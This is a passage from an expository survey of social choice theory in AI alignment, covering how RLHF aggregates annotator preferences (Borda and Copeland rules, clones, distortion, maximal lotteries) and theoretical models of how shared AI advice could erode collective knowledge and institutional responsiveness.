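One way around the theorem is to draw one voter by lot and follow that person's ranking. A lie affects the result only if the voter who told it is drawn, and then it hurts them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this "random dictatorship" also works for aligning a model, if each person's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of known features. Under the same assumption, a developer could hold a separate vote on each choice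 the system will face and count only which option each person prefers, so that exaggeration achieves nothing. Both methods are strategyproof, and both pick the best result when all participants want exactly the same thing. The method in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the median of the annotators' estimated preferences. It is approximately strategyproof, and one extreme report can't move the median far.

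### Judgments that contradict each other

People can also vote on statements, which raises a different problem. In the standard example, three judges decide whether a defendant must pay damages. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
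| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority voting can lead a group of judges to accept two premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when every judge reasons correctly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not specific to majority voting. When a group judges two statements and their conjunction, no rule can simultaneously accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all people alike, decide every statement in the same way using only people's judgments on that statement, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments.

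Courts can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the premises, which makes this defendant liable, or only on the conclusion, which doesn't. A developer who let the public vote on a model constitution clause by clause would face the same choice. A majority might agree that an assistant should alert someone when a user is in danger, and that a user who mentions self-harm is in danger, yet reject the clause requiring it to alert someone when a user mentions self-harm.

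### RLHF as an election

Developers who use RLHF already aggregate preferences. Their annotators disagree, and training combines their judgments into one score per answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rule this amounts to.

Fix a question and write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$. If annotators compare every pair equally often, training the reward model means looking for scores $r$ that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss

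$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The loss is high when the scores imply a low probability for choices that annotators often make. Suppose the reward model is free to give each answer any score at all. At the minimum, a tiny change in $r(y)$ leaves the loss unchanged, so its derivative is zero, which works out as

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

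The right side is the number of rivals that $y$ beats, averaged over annotators. This average is called the *Borda count* of $y$, after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each answer tied with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda count. With unrestricted scores, RLHF therefore ranks answers by the Borda rule.

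Suppose 55 annotators rank answer A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. Each row of the table shows how many annotators prefer its answer to each of the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

B wins, although 55% of annotators prefer A to B. If C's score is 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. These scores imply that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. C has no chance of winning, but its presence changes the winner, which violates Arrow's independence condition. The majority could also make A win by lying, if at least 36 of A's 55 supporters falsely ranked C above B.

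Training makes the language model give B more often. It multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^{0.53k}$, where $k$ measures how strongly the developer trains the model. The odds rise by a factor of 1.7 when $k=1$ and by a factor of about 200 when $k=10$.

Whether B is the wrong answer is a value judgment. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) find it counterintuitive that Borda picks red in a similar case where three out of five people prefer blue. But B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45 people. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda favors compromises that no group strongly opposes, with the drawback that bland answers can beat distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why some models feel like "the safe average", in addition to any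 deliberate safety training.

Developers can also change the rule without noticing. Many reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a majority label before training, to remove noise. This turns Borda into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so the same 100 annotators would now produce a model that prefers A.

### Near-duplicate answers

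In the example, answer C could be a clumsier wording of B. Everyone then ranks B just above C, so adding C gives B another 100 wins and A only 55. Voting theorists call such options *clones*. They are rare in elections, but a language model asked the same question several times will produce many versions of the same answer.

The number of versions of an option can change which option wins, even when annotators are indifferent between the versions. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 55 prefer A to B, 55 prefer A to C, and 60 prefer B to C. With one version of C, A beats B by 110 pairwise votes to 105. If the developer samples three equally good versions of C, B beats A by 225 to 220, although no annotator's opinion has changed.

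Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Three versions of C then split the weight that one version would have had, and A wins again. Their guarantee assumes that people's support changes gradually as the wording changes. In the first example, if everyone prefers B to its clumsy copy C, B still wins even when B and C count half as much as A. The method also needs a measure of how close two answers are, and one based on wording might treat "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" as near-copies.

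### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

If everyone prefers one answer to another, Borda at least always gives the preferred answer the higher count. But a real reward model can't store a separate score for each answer. It computes scores from features of the text so that it can judge answers no annotator has seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can produce a model that ranks two answers in the opposite order to every annotator.

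In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how this happens with an example that needs only one annotator. Suppose the features are detail and courtesy, and the annotator gives detail a weight of 0.1 and courtesy a weight of 1.

| | Detail | Courtesy | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
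| Answer C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The annotator prefers A to C and C to B. If the overall size of the reward model's weights is limited, training reduces the loss most by putting nearly all of the weight on detail, because A differs widely from the other two answers in detail. C has slightly less detail than B, so the reward model ranks it last. The annotator clearly preferred C to B, but that preference concerned a small difference, and satisfying it would have used weight that reduced the loss more elsewhere. Disagreements among several annotators have a similar effect without an explicit limit, because large gaps in score increase the loss on comparisons that annotators dispute.

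A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. Annotators in a large group rarely all agree, so they think the result matters more for models trained on a few written principles, where each principle is treated as a voter. Such a model could give an answer a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

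These proofs use data built to cause the failure, so they show that it can happen but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum models do satisfy unanimity if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. No real dataset meets this condition, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which answers to compare.

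### How much people care

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, yet A wins by 60 to 40. The vote would be the same if the 60 strongly preferred A and the 40 only slightly preferred B, but then A would be the better answer.

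People who only slightly prefer one answer may sometimes choose the other, so the consistency of their choices gives some information about how strong their preference is. Halpern and colleagues show that comparisons pooled across people still don't identify the answer with the highest average welfare. The probability of choosing an answer doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of the preference, so populations with different average welfare can produce the same pooled results.

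Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare this can cost. They define the *distortion* of a method as the highest average welfare that any model could achieve, divided by the average welfare the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half of what was possible. In their setup, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $u$ is the person's valuation and a higher $\beta$ means that choices follow valuations more closely. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

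$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 4.6$, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and the formula gives 2.35. So even with unlimited data, the best possible method may achieve only 43% of the achievable welfare. The proof uses an example in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority places a tiny value on every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, and no method can find the valuable answer except by luck.

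Borda's distortion is higher than this minimum but at most its square, about 5.5 in the example. RLHF can do much worse, because developers limit how far training may move the model from its original behavior. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers, A, B and C. Annotators nearly always compare A or B with C, but the original model almost never produces C. The reward model learns mainly how A and B fare against C and ranks A and B in the wrong order, although they are the only answers the trained model can realistically give. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

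Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the original model produces. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This counts strongly against reading the earlier result as a general indictment of RLHF, though a developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers could still have a mismatch.

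Collecting slightly more information from each annotator also helps. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary, two comparisons per annotator reveal the whole range of preferences in the population. Asking annotators to choose the best of three answers can do the same, and the time they take to choose also gives some information about how much they care.

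### Lotteries instead of winners

Ann, Ben and Cara can't agree on one response, but they could agree on a lottery. If the assistant argues, presents both sides and declines with a chance of one-third each, no alternative beats the lottery on average. In general, a *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities $p$ for the answers such that, for any rival set of probabilities $q$,

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,\big[P(y \succ z)-P(z \succ y)\big] \ge 0.$$

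So if one answer is drawn from the lottery and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first as prefer the second. Such a lottery always exists, by a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the idea to a language model. The developer trains the model against versions of itself, without a reward model, to find behavior that no other version can beat in comparisons.

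When one answer beats every other by a majority, the method chooses it, so it always gives A in the example with 55 and 45 annotators. When there is a Condorcet cycle, it mixes answers. Adding an exact copy of an answer changes nothing. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the method's distortion equals the minimum in their formula, regardless of which pairs the annotators compare and how close the model has to stay to its original behavior.

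It can't recover information that the comparisons don't record, so the worst case with $\beta = 4.6$ is still 2.35. Near-copies can still change the lottery. In the example, it always chooses A, the majority's choice, even though 45 people rank A last, whereas Borda would have chosen a compromise. When there is a cycle, two users who ask the same question may also get different responses by chance. Conitzer and colleagues see some merit in this for controversial questions, because any fixed answer leaves out considerations on one side.

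### Representing groups in proportion

A legislature can give each large group some of its seats instead of choosing the single most popular person in the country. *Generative social choice* does something similar with text. In the paper that introduced it, Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues take people's free-form opinions and produce a short list of statements that represents those people.

Suppose 100 people write what they think about chatbots, and the organizers want five statements. Each group of 20 people then has a claim to one statement. A language model writes the statement that would get the strongest support from some group of 20, measured by the group's least enthusiastic member. Those 20 people drop out, and the process repeats with the remaining 80. Ordinary voting theory needs a fixed list of candidates, but here the model can write a statement that nobody had proposed. The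 process roughly guarantees that no 20 people who share a strong view all end up with statements they like much less. This guarantee holds only if the model finds the best statement and correctly predicts how people would rate it, which researchers have to test by asking people.

If 55 people are on one side of an issue and 45 on the other, each side could claim two of the five statements, and the remaining 15 and 5 people would share the last one. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that an assistant could present such a list as bullet points. Stray and colleagues tested balanced answers on abortion, which resemble a list of two statements but gave each side equal space whatever its size. A list doesn't help when the assistant has to choose a single action, such as answering or refusing. A group smaller than 20 also has no claim to a statement of its own.

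### Do the theorems matter in practice?

Engineers reasonably object that Arrow's theorem concerns every possible combination of rankings, but a developer only has to deal with the combinations that occur. People's rankings are far from random, and cycles seem uncommon in real elections. RLHF has also produced assistants that hundreds of millions of people choose to use. On most requests, such as fixing a bug or summarizing a report, people largely agree on what makes a good answer.

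In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) models alignment as a decision based on a sample of people and issues. He finds that for yes-or-no issues, majority voting on a large enough sample comes close to satisfying as many people as possible. For issues with three or more outcomes, he proves impossibility theorems much like Arrow's. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF does not usually break down just because users differ.

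It is unclear how often majority preferences form cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if each comparison comes from a single annotator, and another that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. The second result depends on how preferences are assumed to be randomly distributed. If people rank three options completely at random, the chance of a cycle instead approaches about 9% as the number of voters grows. That chance rises with the number of options, and a language model can give an enormous number of answers to one question.

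So Arrow's theorem probably matters less to a developer than its fame suggests. The Borda theorem is harder to dismiss, because it describes what unrestricted reward learning does with every set of comparisons. In the example with 55 and 45 annotators, the training method determines whether the majority's preference or a compromise wins, though nobody decided that it should. This happens without any cycles, dishonest annotators or unusual opinions. The choice between the two decides the outcome on contested requests and makes little difference where annotators agree.

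It is uncertain how closely a real reward model follows Borda. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) discusses how differences between elections and RLHF affect what the classic theorems imply. Voters rank a short list of candidates, whereas annotators compare a few pairs of answers from a practically unlimited set, and the reward model has to estimate the remaining preferences. An audit could compare a trained model's choices with the winners under several voting rules, on questions where those rules produce different winners.

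### Choices that no theorem makes

Theorems about voting rules take the voters as given, so someone has to decide who votes. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system affects, including small children and animals, who would need representatives. Since nobody can ask them all, a developer could draw a representative sample, let people elect delegates or let them hand their vote to someone they trust. In practice, developers have mostly recruited annotators through crowdwork sites and contractors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on such a group doesn't optimize society's preferences. Recruitment alone can decide the result. In the Borda example, A wins once its supporters exceed two-thirds of the pool, so a contractor that hired 70 of them instead of 55 would change the model's answer.

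The developer also decides what to ask. Conitzer and colleagues want questions that people find natural, that reveal what they value and that a training method can use. Open-ended comments are natural and revealing, but current methods can't easily train on them. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be easy and usable but would reveal nothing about their values. The wording matters too. The ten people would each give a high rating to advice to keep their $10, but if asked to choose between worlds, they would all choose one in which everyone contributes.

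Then there is the choice of rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda elects C, by 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, which the ranked pairs method breaks at the narrowest majority, electing B. The maximal lottery picks B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. Each rule has respectable arguments behind it, and any of the three options can win on the same ballots, depending on the rule.

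Even if we knew exactly how much everyone cares, someone would still have to decide how much equality matters. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's welfare instead of adding it ranks the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that similar choices arise throughout development, from whether to build the system at all to which training data and objectives to use. At each stage, some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others'. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to set these weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. Somebody would first have to choose the council's members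 and its voting rule.

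## Theoretical models of how AI could damage collective reasoning

An AI system can make every member of a group better informed and still make the group's decisions worse. In an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, 101 people are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, so their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of one AI model that is right 70% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by ten percentage points. But the majority's accuracy falls to 70%, because all 101 votes are wrong whenever the model is.

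### When people copy the same model

The damage comes entirely from the shared errors. If each person had a separate adviser that was right 70% of the time, and the advisers erred independently, the majority would almost always be right. If the group split evenly among five such advisers, the majority would be right 84% of the time. Five AI models trained on much the same text would probably do worse, since they would share some errors.

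Most of the damage occurs even if only a minority copies:

| People who copy the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 101 | 70% |

The 30 people who copy the model all vote the same way. When the model is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 71 people (72%) are right, and each of them has only a 60% chance of being right.

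The problem disappears if the model is accurate enough. If everyone copies a model that is right 99% of the time, the majority is right slightly more often than when people answer independently. The break-even accuracy is about 98%. With a weaker model, the group would do best if everyone answered before seeing the model's answer, which would then count as about two votes, because an independent source that is right 70% of the time should get roughly twice the weight of one that is right 60% of the time.

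The calculation exaggerates the loss for most real groups, whose errors were never fully independent. People who all used to repeat one newspaper that was right 60% of the time would gain by switching to the model. The loss also occurs only in decisions people make together. If each person acts alone on the answer, as when choosing a treatment for their own back pain, being right 70% of the time is better.

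People's own knowledge stays the same in this calculation, but in reality somebody has to keep learning as the world changes. Anthropologists call this problem Rogers' paradox. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads until copiers, whose knowledge is often out of date, do no better than learners. The population is then no better off than if nobody could copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy an AI system that tracked the population's average belief. The paradox persisted unless people whose copied answer failed could then learn for themselves.

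### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when AI advice removes the reason to learn. In the model, good decisions require both *general knowledge*, such as a doctor's understanding of how diseases work, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can't interpret the symptoms.

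The same effort can solve a person's own problem and produce knowledge that is useful to others. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own program and learns something that would help other programmers. The programmer's reward is the working program, and the benefit to others is an externality. As in the ten-dollar game, people therefore contribute less than would be best for the group, even before AI arrives. AI advice solves the programmer's own problem, which removes much of the remaining reason to make the effort.

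The model measures knowledge by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let $X$ be the precision of general knowledge and $G(X)$ the chance that an estimate with that precision is close enough to the truth. In a simplified version, each person chooses an effort $e$ to maximize

$$G(X)\,G(s+e+a)-\frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Here $s$ is what the person already knows about their own case, $a$ is the accuracy of the AI advice, and the last term is the disutility of effort, with $\alpha > 1$. General knowledge multiplies the benefit of effort, so people have more reason to make an effort when general knowledge is greater. Better advice makes effort less worthwhile because $G$ flattens out, so extra precision adds little when the advice is already good.

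General knowledge changes from one generation to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+k\,e_t}+d.$$

The number $k$ reflects how much general knowledge people's effort yields and how widely they share it. The number $d$ reflects how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete as the world changes. AI does not appear in this equation, so it affects general knowledge only by changing how much effort people make.

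The table shows where the two equations settle in an invented case with $s=1$, $\alpha=2$, $k=10$ and $d=0.1$.

| Accuracy of AI advice ($a$) | General part right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 2 | 82% | 92% | 76% |
| 5 | 59% | 99% | 58% |
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% | 26% |

Moderately good advice helps because people mainly lacked knowledge of their own case. Once they are right about their own case 92% of the time, better advice adds little accuracy there, but it still reduces effort and therefore general knowledge. In the last row, each person does better by using the advice than by ignoring it, and no individual's effort would noticeably restore the general knowledge that everyone has lost.

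### Two possible futures

In the invented case, a society that loses most of its general knowledge eventually recovers to the level in the table. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that recovery can fail if effort is very *elastic*, meaning that people cut it sharply when the reward falls. The elasticity would have to exceed 4, so that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than about 4%.

That number comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge with the effort people choose. When general knowledge $X$ is scarce, the effort needed is proportional to $X^2$, and the effort people choose is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. If general knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, the effort people choose falls to an eighth. That isn't enough, so general knowledge shrinks further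 and effort falls again.

A society with such elastic effort has two stable long-run states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. Acemoglu and colleagues call the second state *knowledge collapse*. A tipping point separates the two, and better advice raises it, so a society needs more general knowledge to avoid collapse. If the advice is accurate enough, the high-knowledge state disappears and every such society collapses, however much general knowledge it starts with.

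The paper proposes that a regulator deliberately make AI advice worse, in two phases. The regulator would first block the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and the society's general knowledge rises past the tipping point. It would then allow advice again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that maximizes long-run welfare. The MIT Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), calls both phases necessary in general, but the original paper drops the first when a society already has enough general knowledge. The paper ranks policies by average welfare over an endless future, so the losses of people who live through the first phase don't affect the ranking.

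Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that anyone would adopt the cap. No developer gains by making its own product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in a treaty that limits accuracy. They prefer the other remedy, getting better at pooling and sharing what people learn. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But in a society that already shares knowledge very widely, each further doubling of the number of people who share raises the AI accuracy it can withstand by only a fixed amount.

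### How much the model proves

A model like this one can show that an outcome is possible and which conditions produce it, but not how large or likely the effect is without measurements. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical". Kallel and El Louadi regard the missing estimate of elasticity as the most important gap. They expect the elasticity to vary by occupation, since doctors, for example, have to keep learning to retain their licenses. An elasticity of 4 would be high compared with other economic behavior. Studies of individual workers usually find that hours of work respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, although learning may be easier to cut back on than work hours.

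Kallel and El Louadi also argue that there is no meaningful region of collapse when elasticity is low. They are right that low elasticity prevents the trap, but they underestimate erosion. In the invented case, elasticity is only 1, yet the chance of getting the general part right falls from 94% to 26%. In the original model too, welfare falls toward zero as accuracy increases without limit, even when effort is not elastic enough to create a trap.

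Their stronger objection is that AI can also create general knowledge. AlphaFold, for example, predicted the structures of proteins, and biologists everywhere can use the results. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this by adding a fixed flow of knowledge from AI. This prevents total collapse, but better advice still reduces general knowledge. Keeping the flow fixed as advice improves is questionable if the same technical progress improves both advice and discovery. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy, and general knowledge can then rise. The outcome depends on whether AI adds general knowledge faster than it discourages people from producing it.

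They also list observations that would count against the model. People might spend the time they save on work that others can learn from, or AI advice might stay good for many years in fields where people have stopped contributing. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fits the model, but programmers may be having the same discussions in private.

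### Grandmothers and apprentices

Everyone in the model is alike, and each generation makes one choice about effort and then disappears. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap. Anthropologists have found that in every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and remain productive, and much of their work benefits younger relatives. Senior doctors and engineers play a similar role when they train others and maintain standards. AI advice doesn't remove their reason to do this, because they weren't doing it to solve their own problems.

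Such people add a constant to $k\,e_t$, just as a fixed flow of knowledge from AI would, so general knowledge can't fall to zero. Suppose that in the invented case experts supply only one-twentieth as much general knowledge as everyone together supplied without AI. With the most accurate advice, people then get both parts right 67% of the time instead of 26%. That is about as good as having no AI, but worse than the 76% that moderately accurate advice achieves without the experts. Robbins is therefore right that the model's most dramatic result depends on leaving these people out, but more accurate advice can still do harm when they are included.

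A society with plenty of experts now could have too few in 30 years, depending on how firms use AI. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn skills that are hard to write down by working alongside experts. Automating entry-level work raises output at first, but it can reduce growth and welfare if novices end up working with less capable experts, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Technology that lets more novices learn from the best experts has the opposite effect.

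### An AI that learns from the people it teaches

People's beliefs can also become distorted without anyone learning less. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI system that trains on what people believe while people take some of their beliefs from the AI. They start from the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person begins with one noisy estimate of some quantity, such as how many people in a city have the flu. In every round, each person's new belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to:

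$$p_i(t+1)=\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t).$$

The weight $T_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ listens to person $j$. Under mild conditions on who listens to whom, everyone eventually agrees. All the initial estimates are equally reliable, so the group's best estimate is their simple average. The *learning gap* is the distance between that average and the belief the group settles on.

Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and people are five times as likely to be in contact with a member of their own group as with a member of the other. Majority members then give 9% of their attention to the minority, while minority members give 29% of theirs to the majority. If the majority's first estimates average 1 and the minority's average 0, the best pooled estimate is 0.67, but the two groups together settle on 0.76, which is a learning gap of 0.09.

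The AI system updates its output $a$ by the rule

$$a(t+1)=\rho\,a(t)+(1-\rho)\,m(t),$$

where $m(t)$ is an average of people's current beliefs, weighted by how much each group contributes to the training data. A low $\rho$ means that the system updates quickly. People then mix its output with what they hear from one another. If $\rho$ is one-half, people give the AI half the weight, and 90% of the training weight is on the majority, the group settles on 0.86 and the learning gap doubles. If the training weights match the groups' sizes, the group settles on 0.69, which is better than without AI.

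A developer who knew exactly who talks to whom could therefore choose weights that help. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a developer who doesn't know how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. They prove that if the system updates faster than some threshold, practically no choice of weights improves learning in every situation considered. With slower updating, some choices do. A fast system trains on beliefs that already reflect the majority's excess influence and the system's own recent output, then feeds those beliefs back. Giving extra weight to the minority isn't a reliable remedy. When people rely only lightly on the AI, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but can do harm at low or high levels.

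A set of weights must help in every situation the proof covers, so one that helped in 99% of them would still fail. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, these situations include people being more than 40 times as likely to be in contact with their own group, and every level of reliance from almost none to almost total. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for fast systems, but it doesn't show that fast updating usually does harm.

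Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. For example, a fishing town might know about fish stocks and a farming valley about soil. A local AI for each topic, trained only on the people who know about it and trusted most by them, improves beliefs about both topics. A single global AI does worse than the local ones on at least one topic. It has to use the same training weights for both, so giving the fishing town more weight improves beliefs about fish stocks but worsens beliefs about soil.

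This comparison gives the local systems a large advantage because their designers already know who is informed, while the global system can't favor fishers on one question and farmers on another. A general-purpose language model might be able to do that if its training data or user ratings identify who knows what. The global system also averages in people who know nothing about a topic, treating their starting belief of zero as an opinion. Nobody, including the AI, receives new evidence after the first round, so the theoretical model can't represent a system that corrects people's beliefs by reading the city's hospital records.

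### Reliable answers that nobody understands

In these models, knowledge means having accurate beliefs. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that people also need to understand why their beliefs are true. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. *Reliabilists* require only that it come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight. *Internalists* also require that the believer have access to the reasons for it. An engineer who can follow a proof of the Pythagorean theorem has both kinds of justification, while one who uses the theorem without knowing a proof has only the reliabilist kind.

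Hila accepts that nobody can check everything, so people have to rely on one another. But relying on others works only because somebody in each field does check, and Hila thinks professionals have a duty to do so in their own field. Language models reliably pass on conclusions that other people reasoned out earlier. The more reliable the models become, the less reason a professional has to understand those conclusions. If enough professionals stop trying to understand them, society may still hold mostly true beliefs for a while, but fewer people will be able to notice an error or extend the knowledge to a new case. Hila therefore proposes norms for individual users, rules within institutions and, where necessary, legal limits on how language models present information.

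A reliabilist would reply that beliefs from a reliable AI are justified, so nothing has gone wrong until accuracy falls. This answers the claim that people's beliefs become less justified, but it doesn't solve the practical problem that people who all copy one model can't outvote it when it is wrong. The 101 people who copied one model had this problem even though the model was fairly reliable. People who check the model's reasons can restore some of the group's ability to outvote it.

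It is less clear that people will stop checking. A language model can state a theorem and also explain its proof, and a student who asks for the explanation may understand more. Hila also assumes that only humans can supply reflective knowledge for now, because language models don't understand language. But a computer program can verify a formal proof without understanding it in Hila's sense, so some checking could continue even if fewer people did it. Hila doesn't estimate how much understanding people give up.

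### Institutions that no longer need people

Even a society whose members reason well depends on institutions that respond to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could make institutions less responsive even if no AI system rebels or suddenly becomes more capable. People influence governments and companies *explicitly*, by voting or choosing what to buy, and *implicitly*, because these institutions need human work and thought to function. A government funded by its citizens' income taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. It would lose much of that reason if most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies.

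Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. As workers lose income, they also lose influence as consumers, and companies that profit from the change can spend some of their gains on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues use this last step to answer the objection that people would notice the problem and stop it, since the government and culture they would use to resist are changing too. In a milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worst, they can no longer afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

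The argument has no equations, so it doesn't identify a threshold at which institutions would stop serving people. It may also put too much weight on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments spend heavily on them because they vote and many people think they deserve support. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, although many other oil states are autocracies. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway's government still relied on people who could refuse orders, such as officials, police and soldiers, and a government run largely by AI would not.

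People could also keep their economic influence by owning the AI companies, directly or through public funds. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in the milder outcome but expect owners to delegate more and more decisions to AI. Their own figures show no overall shift away from human workers and consumers in the US economy so far. Labor's share of output has stayed at about 60% for over a century, and consumer spending still makes up around 70% of output.

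## Experiments on AI, group diversity and persuasion

Copying one AI model does the most damage to a group when it makes people's errors more alike. Experiments can test for this effect by giving AI to randomly chosen people and comparing their work with that of people without it.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence plot idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5%, and access to up to five raised them by 8%. Usefulness ratings, which roughly measured how publishable a story was, rose by 4% and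 9% respectively. Writers who did badly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

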